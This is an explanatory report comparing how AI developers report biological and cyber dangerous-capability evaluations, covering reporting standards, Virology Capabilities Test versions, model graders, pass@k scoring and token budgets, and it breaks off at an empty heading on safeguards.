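Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that no report met. One requires an example question from each test. Anthropic's report described 33 private questions on biological weapons, including steps in turning an agent into a weapon. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether it could answer with a summary instead of precise technical instructions. One example question would probably have made this clear. OpenAI had published a partly redacted example in a 2024 study, so companies can share examples safely.

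No report described its elicitation in full either, though all three gave some basic information. For full credit, a developer has to explain how it designed the prompts, which tools and scaffold the model had, what sampling settings it used, and how much time or text it allowed. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on o3 that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, but without these details a reader can't judge how far above that bound the model's ability might be.

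The remaining gap is the most serious because it affects every conclusion in a report. None of the companies said concretely which results would have changed its mind. Anthropic published a threshold for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine their results. If a model passed the threshold on two tests out of four and the company judged the risk acceptable, readers could not tell whether a third pass would have changed that judgment. Without committing to an answer in advance, a company can justify releasing a model with almost any set of scores.

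Companies may have good reason to rely on judgement rather than a fixed rule, since nobody yet knows how much weight each test deserves. Reed and colleagues therefore ask companies only to publish, before testing, an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. Companies could revise this set later. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally, so publishing them would take little extra work.

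### The case for saying less

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists three things evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with safety-critical information, adversarial test findings that could help malicious people, and test questions that might leak into training data.

STREAM allows redaction and statements from third parties. In one of its invented examples, the model must write a protocol for enhancing a pathogen. The developer has blacked out the organism, the characteristic to enhance and all the laboratory steps, but left in the instructions and the approximate length of the answer. A reader can still tell that the model had to write a long procedure itself, which is much harder than choosing among multiple-choice options.

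Secrecy is a reasonable excuse for only some of the gaps. A detailed account of elicitation could show an attacker how to draw out more of a model's capabilities and might also be commercially valuable, so a statement from an outside institute is the sensible solution. But it is hard to see how anyone could misuse a confidence interval, the number of questions in a test, or the results that would have made a company more worried.

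Leaked questions may also end up in a later model's training data, and that model could then score well from memory. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one example carries much less risk than publishing the whole test. In a set of 33 questions, one example exposes 3% of the material, and the developer could drop that question from future tests.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules and that several teams, including outside evaluators, may contribute results. They say that a few sentences are enough for many criteria, and they supply a three-page template in which a developer can state details shared across tests once. Still, 18 of the 23 criteria apply separately to each test, so a report on six tests could need up to 108 answers for those criteria, or fewer if the tests share details.

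Developers should already have most of those answers, because running a test requires choosing a model version, a prompt and a number of questions. A human baseline takes much more work, but STREAM accepts a reasoned explanation of why there isn't one. One criterion also covers how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release, which in some past releases was only days or hours. Readers should know if a company had no time to describe its tests, because it may not have had time to interpret them properly either.

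Besides allowing checks on a company's claims, disclosure can help outside experts find errors in a method before other developers copy it, and help governments prepare earlier for an ability that is close to a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues also point to industries in which companies controlled the evidence about their own products. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

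### Extensions and later work

McCaslin and colleagues called their standard "version 1" and expected to revise it. They thought extending it to cyber attack or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. That seems right for the criteria on model versions, uncertainty and baselines. A cyber version would probably need more questions about tools and attempts and fewer about graders, since software can check whether a model has found the hidden text. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still describes STREAM as a standard for chemical and biological capabilities.

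Uplift studies would need more new criteria. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run such studies and published preliminary advice based on their answers. For safety, researchers may ask participants to make a harmless organism instead of a dangerous one, and the substitute may be easier or harder to make. A study that lasts a few days may miss what a novice could learn from a model over several months. Many interviewees strongly doubted that planning an attack on paper is a good proxy for carrying one out. McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to report how they chose the task, why they measured success as they did, and whether they consulted experts.

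It is unclear whether developers have started to follow STREAM. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, still lists the open-ended ProtocolQA test, so researchers could repeat that part of the comparison to see whether OpenAI now reports more detail. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but three reports from one spring can't establish a trend.

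Other groups are working on related standards. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model inside the company. Such a model may do a lot of work before the developer publishes its system card. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) sets out plans for a shared template for reporting biological tests. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs the group with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The participants come from organisations that develop or run such tests in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The template would include the decision each test should inform, which many reports leave vague.

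The group's rules on secrecy are stricter than STREAM's. Members may discuss only public information and must not share exact prompts or ways around safeguards, even with one another. They can therefore improve the form of a report, but they can't verify what a company withholds, whereas a government institute could.

NTI also points out that even if every developer reported everything, the reports couldn't establish that two methods measure the same ability. Full reporting can show whether two results differ because the testers used different systems or procedures, such as setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" in one test and "max" in another. But a compiler with complete records of a multiple-choice virology test and a protocol-writing exercise would still need a separate study to find out whether a high score on one implies a high score on the other.

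### Who ran the test and whether the claims hold up

STREAM calls for little information about the people who run a test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on that context. Its template covers who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, who reviewed the work, and the testers' justifications, assumptions and limitations.

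Staufer and colleagues used the template to score 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. They gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the testers had examined (1.25) and how (1.15), but averaged only 0.35 on the access testers had. Thirteen of the 20 scored 0 on access and none scored 2. This is a serious omission because testers with limited access can miss a lot.

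The average for integrity, which covers how testers were chosen and paid, was 0.15. All seven reports by outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute) scored zero. A zero matters less for a government institute than for a private tester that depends on a developer's goodwill, but readers of either's reports would want to know who chose the tester. As with STREAM, a low score does not prove that the work was bad. A report would get full marks for review if it said that nobody had reviewed the tests and justified this.

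*From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, graded individual claims instead of whole reports or tests. It used a three-point scale to rate how well the documents supported each of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% were in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

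These figures are weak evidence about the companies in the AI Safety Index. Mahule took the claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. The range for the main result, 33.5% to 42.8%, reflects chance variation within that sample and doesn't extend to frontier developers' system cards. A compiler also can't compare Mahule's 38.1% with OpenAI's 11 criteria out of 20, because Mahule measured the share of claims with good support, while Reed and colleagues measured the share of requested details that a company supplied.

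## The Virology Capabilities Test and its incompatible versions

All three model reports that Reed and colleagues graded include some version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the test in April 2025, in a paper by Götting and colleagues. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) counted it among the three public benchmarks that developers used most often to test for biological risk. They considered it much more informative than the other two, LAB-Bench and WMDP, because it targets practical know-how about working with viruses. But developers have run it with different questions and answer formats, so two VCT scores may not be comparable.

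### How virologists wrote and answered the questions

Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the test as an attempt to capture knowledge that virologists pick up from colleagues rather than from textbooks. The test leaves out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that its builders judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are standard in research. A high score therefore means that a model can help with difficult laboratory work, but the test doesn't distinguish help with a vaccine from help with a weapon.

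SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at a conference. Each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, with an average of almost six. SecureBio says 68 of them submitted over 500 questions from their own experiments. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the week of publication, gives the number of experts as 57. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the team dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

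For the human baseline, virologists answered questions in their declared specialities. They had internet access, and according to AI Frontiers they saw no questions they had helped to write or review. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, so the two averages cover different sets of questions. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own set, and o3 beat 94% of them. This comparison is better evidence than the gap between the averages because o3 and the virologist answered the same questions.

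An average of 22.1% seems low for experts in their own fields. The answer key records what several virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse at finding that consensus than it had expected. It also found a few cases in which AI models' answers consistently differed from the key, so the key may contain some errors.

Another reason is the strict scoring. In the multiple-response form, which SecureBio recommends, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. In the easier single-answer form, they only have to pick one correct option.

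Random guessing is unlikely to succeed on the strict form. Someone who guesses true or false for each of four statements has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right, and with ten statements the chance is 1 in 1,024. On a single-answer question with four options, the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 4.

### The same two models in two answer formats

OpenAI's report on o3 used the single-answer form, on which o3 scored no better than its predecessor, o1, at 59% each. SecureBio later tested both models in the recommended form, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

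The recommendation appeared after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Google DeepMind also used the single-answer form for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a report published two months after the test came out.

Guessing explains part of the discrepancy. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. Its score *s* is then:

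*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*

Solving for *k* removes the effect of guessing:

*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The value *c* is the guessing floor, the score a model would get without knowing anything. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing the dangerous capabilities of different models, tested 12 commercial models on a large bank of four-option biology and chemistry questions. In chemistry, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.5%, a gap of 35.5 points. With a floor of 25%, the formula converts these scores to 25% and 73%, a gap of 47 points. Guessing on four-option questions always shrinks a gap by a quarter, because the weaker model has more questions to guess on. *FUSE* also uses this floor in a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question.

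If the VCT's single-answer questions had four options, and o3 could answer 44% of them without guessing and o1 could answer 35%, the formula predicts a score of 58% for o3, almost exactly what OpenAI reported. But it predicts only 51% for o1, eight points below the reported score. Guessing would have narrowed the gap between the two models only from nine points to seven, so it can't be the whole explanation.

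Partial knowledge probably explains some of the rest. A model can often pick the best option without being able to judge every other statement, so o1 may have known enough to keep up with o3 in the easier form. Chance may also have contributed, since two models with the same score on a test of about 320 questions could easily differ by several points in underlying ability. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

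Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have been saturated. That is possible, but 59% would be a surprisingly low ceiling.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern on another test. Meta compared Code World Model, an open model for writing and reasoning about code, with three other open models on its own private questions about laboratory work with biological agents. On 200 single-answer questions, Code World Model scored 69.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 71.8%, a gap of about two points. On 100 multiple-response questions, they scored 28.7% and 40.7%, a gap of twelve points. Anyone who saw only the single-answer scores would have thought the two models about equal. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets contain different questions and each score has a margin of error of between five and nine points.

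### Later versions of the test

Developers have continued to vary the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a second version of the VCT from July 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists other variants in its table of tests, but not their scores.

| Tester and model | Form and questions | Score | Human baseline | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multiple-response, all 322 questions | 43.8%, 37.6% | 22.1% | Not in its post |
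| OpenAI: o3, o1 | Single-answer, early question set | 59% each | Included | No labelled interval |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single-answer, early question set | Higher than earlier Gemini models | None | Labelled intervals |
| xAI: Grok 4.1 | Text-only | Not in the index | Not in the index | Not in the index |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 350 held-out questions, some with images | Not in the index | Not in the index | Not in the index |
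| Meta: Code World Model, gpt-oss-120b | Multiple-response, 101 text-only questions | 23.8%, 40.7% | 22.0% | ±6.2 and ±8.3 points |
| Reflection AI: Beam | Multiple-response, 107 text-only questions from version 2 | 52% | 21.1% | Pooled from three runs |

In the multiple-response form of the test, Beam leads o3 by 52% to 44%, though the comparison isn't quite fair because o3 also had to answer the questions with images. If a compiler kept only the model names and scores, o3 would appear to lead by 59% to 52%, because its 59% comes from a different form of the test.

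The two text-only sets also differ. Version 2 has 279 questions, down from 322, but the number of text-only questions rose from 101 to 107. OpenAI's "held-out" questions, which SecureBio supplied and kept private, outnumber the questions in either version. A developer has good reason to use questions that could not have been in a model's training data, but outsiders then can't run the same test on another model.

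A compiler could partly compare Meta's results with Reflection AI's, because both companies tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting and with the same maximum answer length. If the model's two scores were similar, the change of questions probably mattered little. But one shared model is weak evidence, since the new questions might suit some models better than others.

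The margins of error also limit what the table can show. Code World Model's 23.8% is indistinguishable from the experts' 22.0%, and Meta calls the two roughly equal. Meta's table gives the experts a margin of "±0.0", presumably because it copied a single published figure. No group of people can have a score that exact, so the margin is not meaningful. Beam came third of 13 models, 4.4 points behind GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. With only 107 questions, a different selection could plausibly have changed that order.

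### Human scores from a different test

In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it had improved, but not whether it was close to an expert's level. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with human scores from published papers. In the new chart, Gemini appeared to beat the experts on three of the six tests and to be within the margin of error of their scores on the other three.

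Reed and colleagues' chart shows VCT scores from two answer formats. Gemini's score came from the single-answer form, and the only published human score came from the multiple-response form. They note the difference under the chart, but readers may still compare the bars directly.

The mismatch could be large. If the single-answer questions had four options, random guessing would score 25%, which is higher than the virologists' 22.1%. By the formula above, guessing alone would have raised the virologists' own score to about 42% in the easier form, and partial knowledge would probably have raised it further. Gemini may well have outperformed them anyway, since it scored 37.6% in SecureBio's own test, but the redrawn chart isn't evidence of that.

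Google DeepMind could have avoided the problem by running the recommended form of the test or by giving some virologists the single-answer questions. The first option takes much less work because the human scores already exist.

### Refusals and misread answers

Some of a model's failures on the VCT may be refusals rather than gaps in its knowledge of virology. Reflection AI marks any answer that doesn't exactly match the key as wrong, including refusals, and it did not report VCT refusals separately.

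Reflection AI did report refusals on World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, in which models write free answers to research problems. Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Leaving out the refusals raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth of 13. But it also means that each model is judged on a different set of questions, and one that refuses the hardest questions looks better than it is. Reflection AI sensibly gives both figures.

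Beam's refusal rate on the VCT is hard to guess. In a separate test of refusals, it answered 97.2% of harmless biology questions but refused 67.3% of requests about legitimate research that somebody could exploit. The VCT's questions fall somewhere between these groups. The test excludes the most hazardous material, but many of its questions are about methods that could also help an attacker.

A filter outside the model can have the same effect as a refusal. Jin and colleagues tested commercial models through their public interfaces. In conversations that pressed for harmful help, three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns, and the researchers suspect that a filter removed the replies. Their knowledge test counted empty replies as wrong answers. On that test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% in biology, below the older Opus 4.5's 84.7%, although it did better in chemistry. Blocked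 answers are one possible explanation, and if they are the cause, the biology score reflects the company's safeguards more than the model's knowledge.

The software that reads the answers can also make mistakes. In its prompt, Reflection AI told models to put their chosen letters in place of a word that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software treated those answers as missing. Reflection AI fixed this by removing the sign from every model's answers before scoring. In Meta's tests, Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model also sometimes gave their choices in the wrong format, so Meta used another language model to extract them.

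Such errors can easily change a ranking. If the software had missed one in ten of Beam's correct answers, Beam's score would have fallen from 52% to 47%, below Kimi K3's 50.5%. Readers can't detect these errors from the final percentage, so it helps that both companies described the problem.

Scores also depend on the instructions given before a test. Meta normally ran Code World Model with a standing instruction to reason before it answered. On the text-only chemistry and biology tests, the model did better without it, so Meta removed it. This is good practice for measuring the most a model can do, but a tester who kept the instruction would get a lower score from the same model on the same questions.

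### Tools and rewritten questions

Tools can change what a test measures. LitQA2, one part of LAB-Bench, asks about findings that usually appear in only one scientific paper. Meta ran it twice, first with models answering from memory and then with models able to search a collection that contained all the relevant papers. Scores rose dramatically with search, and LitQA2 was the only part of LAB-Bench on which Meta's models did not stay below the human experts.

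Both versions are reasonable tests. The first measures what a model remembers, and the second measures whether it can find and read a source, which is closer to how people use these systems. But a collection known to contain every answer is easier to search than the whole internet. Meta warns that good tools can hide differences between models, because even a weaker model can copy an answer once it finds the right page.

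Developers can also change the questions, as OpenAI did in its written-answer version of ProtocolQA. In the original, the question writers introduce a mistake into a published laboratory protocol, and the model has to choose the correction that would fix the experiment. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial mistakes resemble real ones, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

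Written answers don't solve either problem, but they prevent a model from guessing or working backwards from the options. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA and human experts 79%, without specifying which format either figure came from. If both took the multiple-choice version, the scores show that o3 was about as good as the experts at choosing a correction, but not that it could have written one unaided.

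OpenAI's human baseline comes from people who answered its written version, so its comparison between people and models doesn't have the mismatch that affected Gemini's. The versions also differ in their number of questions, which is another obstacle for anyone compiling the results. OpenAI's version has 108, while Meta describes the multiple-choice test it ran as having 82.

### When one model grades another

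Software can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but written answers need a grader. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model. Jin and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader matters. They gave their 12 models 200 risky requests about chemistry and biology. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rated how complete and usable the answers were from 0 to 100, and five graders from other model families then rated 360 of the same answers.

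GPT-4o mini rated answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the other graders did on average. For other model families, the difference was 1.4 to 2.6 points. The simplest explanation is that the grader favours answers from its own family. GPT-4o mini may have been right and the others may have scored GPT models too low, but five graders of different origins seem unlikely to share that bias.

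An extra five or six points matters a lot because the averages of all 12 models were within 8.6 points of one another. GPT-5.4 had the fifth-highest average, but subtracting the extra points would put it close to the bottom. The bias made GPT models look more dangerous, because a high rating on this scale means more usable harmful content, whereas on a test of ordinary skill it would make them look better.

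The researchers also asked three human experts to rate 50 of the answers. The experts largely agreed with one another, but GPT-4o mini rated the answers 18.4 points higher than they did on average. It ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be identical). Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader only to rank models, not to measure how dangerous each one is. This is sensible, but the bias towards GPT models affects rankings too.

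Using several graders reduces the problem. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI used the majority verdict of three models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, so no grader could decide a result alone. However, all three were also among the models tested, so each helped grade its own answers. The top score, 47.9%, went to Kimi K3, which is in the same family as Kimi K2.6. The score may be deserved, but using graders unrelated to the tested models would have removed the doubt.

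## Cyber tests and the effect of attempts, budgets and safeguards

Cyber tests rarely need an expert or a second model to grade them, because software can check whether a model has found a hidden string or triggered a flaw. Their scores are still hard to compare because they depend on how many attempts the model had at each task, how much text it could read and write, and whether its safeguards were on, all of which vary between developers.

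### Challenges, known flaws and simulated networks

Capture-the-flag challenges are self-contained puzzles. Developers probably cite the Cybench set most often. TakeOverBench, an online tracker of AI benchmarks, describes it as 40 tasks from professional competitions. According to AI World, the hardest task took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute warns that its own capture-the-flag tasks cover only some of the abilities a real attack requires.

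Vulnerability-reproduction sets use real software. In CyberGym, the model works on open-source programs with known flaws and must show it can trigger a particular one. This is closer to real security work than a puzzle is, but a high score doesn't show that the model could find an unknown flaw. Vals AI runs a similar benchmark, CyberBench, in which the model must also write a patch that removes the flaw without breaking the program, which is a skill defenders need.

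A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to complete a long series of steps. Finishing is much harder than any single step. If a range has 32 independent steps and a model succeeds at each of them 96% of the time, it will finish 27% of its runs. At 98% per step, it will finish 52%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the example shows why a small gain in reliability can look like a sudden jump in ability.

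### How four companies set up their tests

The Future of Life Institute's sheet on cyber risk has enough detail to compare four of the nine companies. A dash in the table means the information is not in the sheet, although it may be in the company's own report.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35 Cybench challenges, 1,507 CyberGym tasks, 50 categories of Firefox crash | Professional capture-the-flag challenges, 34 of 40 CVE-Bench challenges, 15 ranges, open-ended work on hardened software | 50 "key skills" challenges (12 of them hard) and a newer set of multi-stage attacks | Knowledge questions, capture-the-flag and real-world challenges, social engineering |
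| Attempts | Five per Firefox category; Cybench unclear | 16 per capture-the-flag challenge and per range, three on CVE-Bench | – | – |
| Tools | A tool for writing down reasoning between steps | Linux machine with security tools installed | Command line, Python, web search | Command line and Python on Kali Linux, a system for security testing |
| Token limit | – | 50 million and 100 million in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | – | – |
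| Partial credit | 0, 0.5 or 1 on Firefox | None on ranges | – | – |
| Version | – | Launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals | With and without Deep Think, an extended reasoning mode | Muse Spark and two modes of the Meta AI assistant |

No two of the four companies' columns have a test in common, so the table can't rank the models.

Anthropic and OpenAI each left out part of a public set of cyber challenges. Anthropic dropped five of the 40 Cybench challenges because of limits in its infrastructure. Its model scored 96% on the other 35, so its score on all 40 could be from 84% to 96.5%, depending on the missing five. OpenAI left out six challenges from CVE-Bench, a set based on publicly catalogued flaws. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's score as 93.1%, which matches 95 successes in 102 runs (34 challenges with three runs each). If the model had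 failed every run of the six missing challenges, its score on the full set would be 79%. There is no sign that either company chose a subset to change its score, but a compiler should copy the number of tasks as well as the percentage.

The tools a model is given also affect its score. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tested ten models from seven providers on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench, another public set. Replacing a standard Linux system with Kali Linux and its security tools raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points. Adding tips for each category of challenge often lowered performance when the model already had good tools.

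Extra reasoning does not always raise scores. On Google DeepMind's cyber tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse in Deep Think mode than without it. The Future of Life Institute's sheet lists Anthropic's setting as "no thinking", although the model could reason through the separate tool. Anthropic turned extended thinking on for most of its biology tests on the same model, so two scores in one company's report can reflect different amounts of reasoning.

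### Counting attempts

Developers often express results as pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Testers usually run each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*. For each task they then estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* would all be failures. The score for the whole test is the average over all tasks.

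If a model solved a task in three of 16 runs, its pass@1 is 3/16, or 18.75%. Its estimated pass@12 is 1 − C(13, 12)/C(16, 12) = 1 − 13/1,820, or 99.3%, because only 13 of the 1,820 possible selections of 12 runs contain no success. Each selection leaves out only four runs, so it misses every success only if all three are among those four.

OpenAI used these values, 16 runs and pass@12, for its capture-the-flag tests of GPT-5.5. The formula gives the following results for a single task.

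| Successes in 16 runs | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 75% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% |
| 5 or more | 31.25% or more | 100% |

A model that solves a task once in 16 attempts still gets three quarters of the credit, and one that solves it five times gets full credit. The Aggregate Digest reports that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. Its average pass@1 on those challenges could therefore be anywhere from about 14%, if it solved every challenge two or three times, to 96%, if it solved nearly all of them on every attempt and never solved the rest. In a column headed "capture the flag", this score would look like a tie with Claude Opus 4.7's 96% on Cybench, although the challenges are different and the scoring rules may be too.

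A compiler cannot convert between pass@1 and pass@10 without the results for each task. Suppose a model's average pass@1 is 20%. If it has a 20% chance on every task, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it has a 40% chance on half the tasks and none on the others, its pass@10 is about 50%, because it solves nearly all of the first half within ten attempts. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 20%.

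A pass@12 estimate for a single task can be less certain than it looks. Three successes in 16 runs give an estimate of 99.3%, but the 95% interval for the true success rate per attempt runs from about 4% to 46%. At 4%, the chance of at least one success in 12 new attempts would be 39%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this uncertainty, but a score of 99.3% on one important task doesn't establish that success is nearly certain.

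Pass@12 is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can retry freely on their own copy of a program, but pass@1 is probably a better guide for attacks on a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

### Two labels for one score

The Future of Life Institute's sheet labels Anthropic's Cybench result "pass@10" in its list of methods but "pass@1 96%" in its list of results. The difference matters because a model that scores 96% on the first attempt is reliable, while one that is allowed ten attempts to reach 96% may not be.

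The 96% is almost certainly pass@1. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, published earlier the same month, gives Cybench results as pass@1, with ten trials per challenge for that model and 30 for older ones. If Anthropic also ran ten trials for Opus 4.7, the figure can't be pass@10. With exactly ten trials, a challenge's pass@10 is either 0% or 100%, so the average over 35 challenges must be a whole number of thirty-fifths. The nearest options are 33/35 (94.3%) and 34/35 (97.1%), and neither rounds to 96%. A pass@1 of 96% is possible, since it corresponds to 336 successes in 350 runs. Most likely, a compiler mistook the number of trials for the value of *k*.

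The same confusion may affect an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. AI World reports that it reached about 100% on Cybench "on pass@30" and that Mythos Preview then did so at the first attempt. The Mythos report also gives Opus 4.6 a perfect pass@1, from 30 trials per challenge. Both can be true because a model that never fails also scores 100% at pass@30, but a reader of AI World would conclude that Opus 4.6 needed many tries.

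Other mistakes in the sheet are easier to notice. The compilers numbered Meta's tests 1, 2, 3 and 7, so either the last number is wrong or they lost three items. They also compared Grok 4.1 with human cybersecurity "experiments", where they presumably meant experts. Such mistakes are normal in a table this size and don't suggest that the rest is unreliable. Checking whether a percentage is possible given the number of tasks and runs takes a minute and will catch some of the more serious mistakes.

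Original documents contain errors as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first stated in one section that a test had a limit of one million tokens. Six days after publication, the company changed this to an unlimited budget, which would alter how readers interpret the result. It also made a trivial correction to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, changing a score on a test unrelated to cyber from 70.7% to 70.6%. A compiler who copied either document on the day of release would now have a wrong entry with a correct citation, which is a reason to record the date or version of the report.

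A correct figure can also mislead once the method changes. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview report, gives Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67%. Nine days later, Anthropic's launch chart for Opus 4.7 listed 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 73.1% for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute's sheet mentions updated harness settings, which probably explain the increase for Opus 4.6. A reader who compared the first reported score for each model would see a gain of about six points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's own comparison shows a slight fall.

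Entries in an index can go out of date. TakeOverBench shows 55% for Cybench, achieved by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the best scores are now at or near 100%. The site does carry a notice that it has had no update for six months.

### Ten runs on a simulated network

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute's write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with a larger improvement on multi-step simulations than on capture-the-flag challenges. ITPro reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. In the institute's later tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

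| Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals are very wide. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but two checkpoints with the same 45% chance of finishing a run would still differ by three or more runs in about a quarter of such comparisons. The tie between GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint is equally weak evidence that the two are similarly capable.

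Three complete runs out of ten are enough to show that the model can finish this range, which no earlier model had done. This would hold even if the true completion rate were 7%. The uncertainty about that rate is a much bigger problem for an index that ranks models by completion rate.

Counting the steps completed in each run would give more information than counting complete runs, which treats a model that always stops at step 31 the same as one that always stops at step 2. The Future of Life Institute's sheet gives a result for Claude Opus 4.7 in hours of human work, with the model getting through about five hours of a range that would take a person more than ten. This shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but it depends on an estimate of how long each part would take a person.

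ITPro quotes the institute's conclusion that Mythos Preview can, once it has network access, attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own. The institute adds that its ranges are easier targets than real environments. A completion rate on the ranges therefore does not estimate how often the model would succeed against an actual company.

### Token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute allows 2.5 million tokens for each task in its standard cyber suite so that it can compare results over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what frontier models can do. The institute and the testing company Irregular found that recent models can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. With the extra tokens, the models succeeded more often and solved some tasks for the first time.

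A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control network. The Aggregate Digest reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 0.1 steps with ten million tokens and 1.4 steps with 100 million. A tester who used only the smaller budget could have concluded that the model had no relevant ability, although it was still far from finishing the attack with the larger one.

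Giving a model more attempts is a poor substitute for giving it longer ones, because it starts each attempt from nothing and cannot build on what it learned about the system in earlier ones. Ten attempts of 2.5 million tokens use as much text as one attempt of 25 million, so an index that recorded only the total number of tokens would not distinguish the two tests. Separate attempts are better, however, if the model tends to commit early to a bad plan.

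The scaffold also affects how much a model can do with a given token budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how staff spent two weeks improving the tools, prompts and structure of an agent that used one leading model. The agent's success rate on their development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, their best scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used. A capable attacker could make similar improvements, so a test with a basic scaffold and a fixed token limit may understate what the model can do with that many tokens.

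The gap between two models can also depend on the budget. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's July 2026 report, describes two newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Claude Opus 5 was close to the more powerful Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but fell behind with six hours. A table with one score per test would show either near equality or a clear gap, depending on which budget the compiler picked. Where a developer publishes results at several budgets, the compiler should keep them all, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising at the largest budget and is therefore only a lower bound.

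### Safeguards on and off

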